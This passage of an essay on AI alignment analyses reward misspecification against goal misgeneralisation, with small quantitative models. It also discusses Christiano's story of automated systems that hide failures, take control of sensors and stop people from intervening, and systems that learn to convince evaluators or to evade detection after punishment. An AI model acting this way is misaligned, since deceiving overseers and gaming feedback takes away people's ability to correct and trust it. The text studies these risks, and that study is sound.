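- Investors would own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but advisers would manipulate them into thinking that their money was having an effect on the world.
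- Police forces would reduce complaints and make people feel safer by hiding failures and suppressing complaints.
- Lawmakers would seem to address real problems while undermining people's ability to notice them.

People would correct some of these proxies for a while, but the corrections would become too complex for them to design. People would then rely on automated trial and error, which needs another measurable goal. There might be no moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because many people really would be getting richer.

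*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms (2026)* gives a simple formula for how optimisation can turn a useful proxy into a harmful one. Let $q$ be the true quality of an answer and $s$ a misleading feature that evaluators also reward. The learned reward is

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s,$$

where $\alpha$ measures how well the reward is aligned with quality. Suppose $\alpha = 0.4$ and a model writes three kinds of answer. Right answers ($q = 1$, $s = 0$) make up 45% and earn 0.4. Plainly wrong answers ($q = 0$, $s = 0$) make up 50% and earn nothing. The remaining 5% are wrong but convincing ($q = 0$, $s = 1$) and earn 0.6.

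The reward looks like a good guide, since right answers earn 0.4 on average and wrong ones only about 0.05. But see what happens if the model writes several answers and submits the one with the highest reward:

| Answers to choose from | Chance that the submitted answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 16 | 44% |
| 64 | 4% |

Selecting from a few answers helps because it removes plainly wrong ones, but selecting from many almost always turns up a wrong answer that is convincing. The reward is the same in both cases, and it would have appeared to work well in a test with four answers.

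The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with a similar result. Feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was correct, but no better at producing correct answers.

Evaluators may also understand less of what they judge. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Christiano imagines automated factories, investors and armies that become too complicated for people to assess directly, so people judge them by results. When a financial adviser puts a client's money into a fraud, or a factory colludes with its auditors, people add a large penalty for problems discovered later, install more cameras and audit the auditors.

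These repairs work for every problem that someone eventually reports, but they also train the systems to ensure that nobody reports one. Meanwhile, machines gradually take over building the sensors and checking the warnings. In the end, the systems take control of the sensors and stop anyone who tries to intervene, while the reports continue to look perfect. Every model in the story generalises "correctly" in that it keeps trying to make things look good to people.

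Christiano didn't present this story as his main forecast. In the story, alignment is harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these. He also described inner alignment as a surprisingly small problem in the story.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that misspecification is inevitable because designers can't fully express what they want in a formal objective, and a reward model learned from human feedback has the same limitation. This supports the claim that misspecification will be frequent, but not that it will be the most harmful failure, since a reward can be slightly wrong about something unimportant.

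Specialists have not agreed on which story is more likely. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) asked 135 researchers how an existential catastrophe caused by AI would have happened, if one occurred. The 75 who replied judged the scenarios roughly equally likely.

### Faster correction can make misspecification dominant

Retraining removes only the errors that the feedback penalises. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano uses this to separate the problem of finding a good objective from the problem of changing conditions. He considers a setting where no single decision or small group of decisions matters much, and where developers can retrain a system before serious damage accumulates. The system may do badly for a while after conditions change, but it then learns from the new data, so the total damage stays small if the objective is right.

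More precisely, let $\rho$ be the most that a single decision can cost, $k$ the delay before the system can learn from it, and $T$ the number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to the order of

$$\rho k\sqrt{T}.$$

The average loss per decision is then proportional to $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$, so making 100 times as many decisions reduces it to a tenth. Ordinary gradient descent has a guarantee of this form under certain conditions, including a convex loss and a fixed target. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but can't prove it. A bad objective is still dangerous when stakes are low, because things could get worse through thousands of small changes that people don't understand.

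We can combine this idea with the earlier model of delayed retraining. Suppose that economic change creates new errors at a rate of $v$ percentage points a month and that the feedback would penalise a share $p$ of them. Retraining removes those after an average delay of $d$ months, so their average level is $pvd$. The feedback approves the remaining errors, which build up to $(1-p)vt$ after $t$ months. The approved errors overtake the others when

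$$t = \frac{p}{1-p}\,d.$$

By the counterfactual test, the errors that the feedback penalises are cases of misgeneralisation and those it approves are cases of misspecification.

| New errors per month ($v$) | Share penalised ($p$) | Average delay ($d$) | Average level of penalised errors | Months until approved errors overtake them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 90% | 6 months | 10.8 points | 54 |
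| 4 points | 90% | 6 months | 21.6 points | 54 |
| 2 points | 90% | 3 months | 5.4 points | 27 |
| 2 points | 50% | 6 months | 6 points | 6 |
| 2 points | 99% | 6 months | 11.9 points | 594 |

Halving the delay halves the misgeneralisation errors, so misspecification becomes the more frequent fault in half the time. Better feedback has a much larger effect, in the opposite direction. If feedback penalises 99% of errors instead of 90%, misspecification takes almost 50 years to overtake misgeneralisation, instead of four and a half.

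In the model, the speed of change, $v$, affects how many errors there are but not which kind is more common. Speed also matters in two ways the model leaves out. If errors cause irreversible harm before the next retraining, misgeneralisation may do the most damage, even though retraining would later have removed it. Rapid change may also leave evaluators unable to understand what they are judging, which would lower $p$ and favour misspecification.

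The model also assumes that nobody finds the approved errors in some other way. In practice, journalists, courts and angry customers find some of them, and companies can then improve their feedback. In Christiano's story, this outside correction stops working.

### Is the shift the real cause?

Dewey's *My understanding of the alignment problem* describes two main ways that current training methods could produce harmful systems, without using the terms "inner" and "outer". One is evaluation breakdown, in which a system's behaviour becomes too sophisticated for its evaluators to understand. The system can then earn good evaluations by hiding bad outcomes, much as a company might use its specialist knowledge to keep information from regulators.

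The other is high-level distribution shift. The broad situation changes, but the basic patterns the system uses to predict and act stay the same, so the system remains competent. For example, it might keep maximising a company's profit during a national emergency, or commit fraud once it can get away with it. Premises 2 and 3 describe a similar situation.

Ngo replied that distribution shift isn't what people are worried about. A system could stay in the same environment and become more intelligent until it realised that it could turn against its developers. Humans developed the skills and goals that make them dangerous to other species in their ancestral environment, and then used them to change their surroundings, so the shift was a consequence of the underlying problem. He added that everything in the real world undergoes distribution shift all the time, so the concept doesn't narrow down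 the problem.

Dewey thought both examples fitted his scheme. If a more capable system finds a new harmful behaviour, either its evaluators fail to recognise the harm or its training never included the situations where it occurs. Humans also plainly ended up in a different distribution of situations, even if they created it themselves.

Ngo then asked whether this made every catastrophe a distribution shift by definition, since none had happened in training. In an analogy he called unfair, he compared it to saying that the main problem in making humans safe is that some of them now live in different places. Most dangerous human behaviour does happen outside sub-Saharan Africa, where humans evolved, but that explains little about the danger.

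If any new situation counts as a shift, almost every failure after release will involve one, and the claim that goal misgeneralisation is most often a necessary cause becomes nearly empty. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' measure is more informative because it counts only situations in which the intended goal and the proxy lead to different results.

Ngo's emphasis on cognition suits a single powerful agent better than a shift caused by many agents together. None of the five hundred lending agents has to plan a change in the economy or even be able to cause one alone. A bank that examined its own agent might discover that the agent favoured salaried applicants, but the bank would also need to know how the other 499 were affecting salaries.

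### How the two failures combine

A system can also learn a wrong goal from wrong feedback and then carry it into new situations. Ngo and colleagues give three reasons why a wrong goal might go along with high reward throughout training:

- The rewards may contain the same error across many tasks. If supervisors often reward answers because of their own false beliefs, a system may learn to be as convincing as possible.
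- The system may fixate on the feedback mechanism, for instance by trying to maximise the number that a supervisor records. This could happen even if the reward was otherwise well specified.
- Some feature of the environment may accompany reward without being what the designers wanted. Many tasks require resources, so a system could learn to value acquiring them for their own sake.

The first of these begins as misspecification, but how much harm it does depends on how it generalises. A system that learned to convince its supervisors might later try to convince auditors or voters, who were not part of its training. Ngo and colleagues point out that desirable goals can generalise in a similar way. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French.

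A system that also learns some good goals may still cause harm. Suppose it wants both to make money and to be honest, but its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours. If it can invent many ways to make money, some will probably be honest by its standards but not by ours. The more strategies it considers, the more likely it is to find one of these.

Punishment can also make matters worse if it teaches a system to misbehave less obviously. Supervisors may then be unable to tell whether the system has improved or only become better at avoiding detection.

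In cases like these, fixing either fault would have prevented the harm, so the better one to fix is whichever is easier to fix or has a solution that also helps with other problems. Christiano expects work on objectives to help with robustness too, since developers who train or test a system on difficult cases need to know what counts as a failure. The remedies for changing conditions are evidence for this, because retraining, worst-case training and monitoring all depend on someone recognising bad behaviour. But even with better feedback, a system could make an irreversible mistake before anyone can respond.

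### Harm without either fault

Some failures fit neither category. AI Impacts describes competition that leads to outcomes nobody wants, because the behaviour that survives best tends to spread. AI could intensify such competition even if every system did exactly what its owner intended.

The petrol stations are a mild example. Their pricing software raised margins, which is presumably what the owners wanted, and the owners would have given it good feedback both before and after the change. By the counterfactual test, then, the software did not have a wrong goal. Its objective could be called misspecified from society's point of view, because it gave no weight to what drivers paid. But the owners never meant to include drivers' interests, so neither better generalisation nor a more accurate measure of profit would lower the price of petrol.
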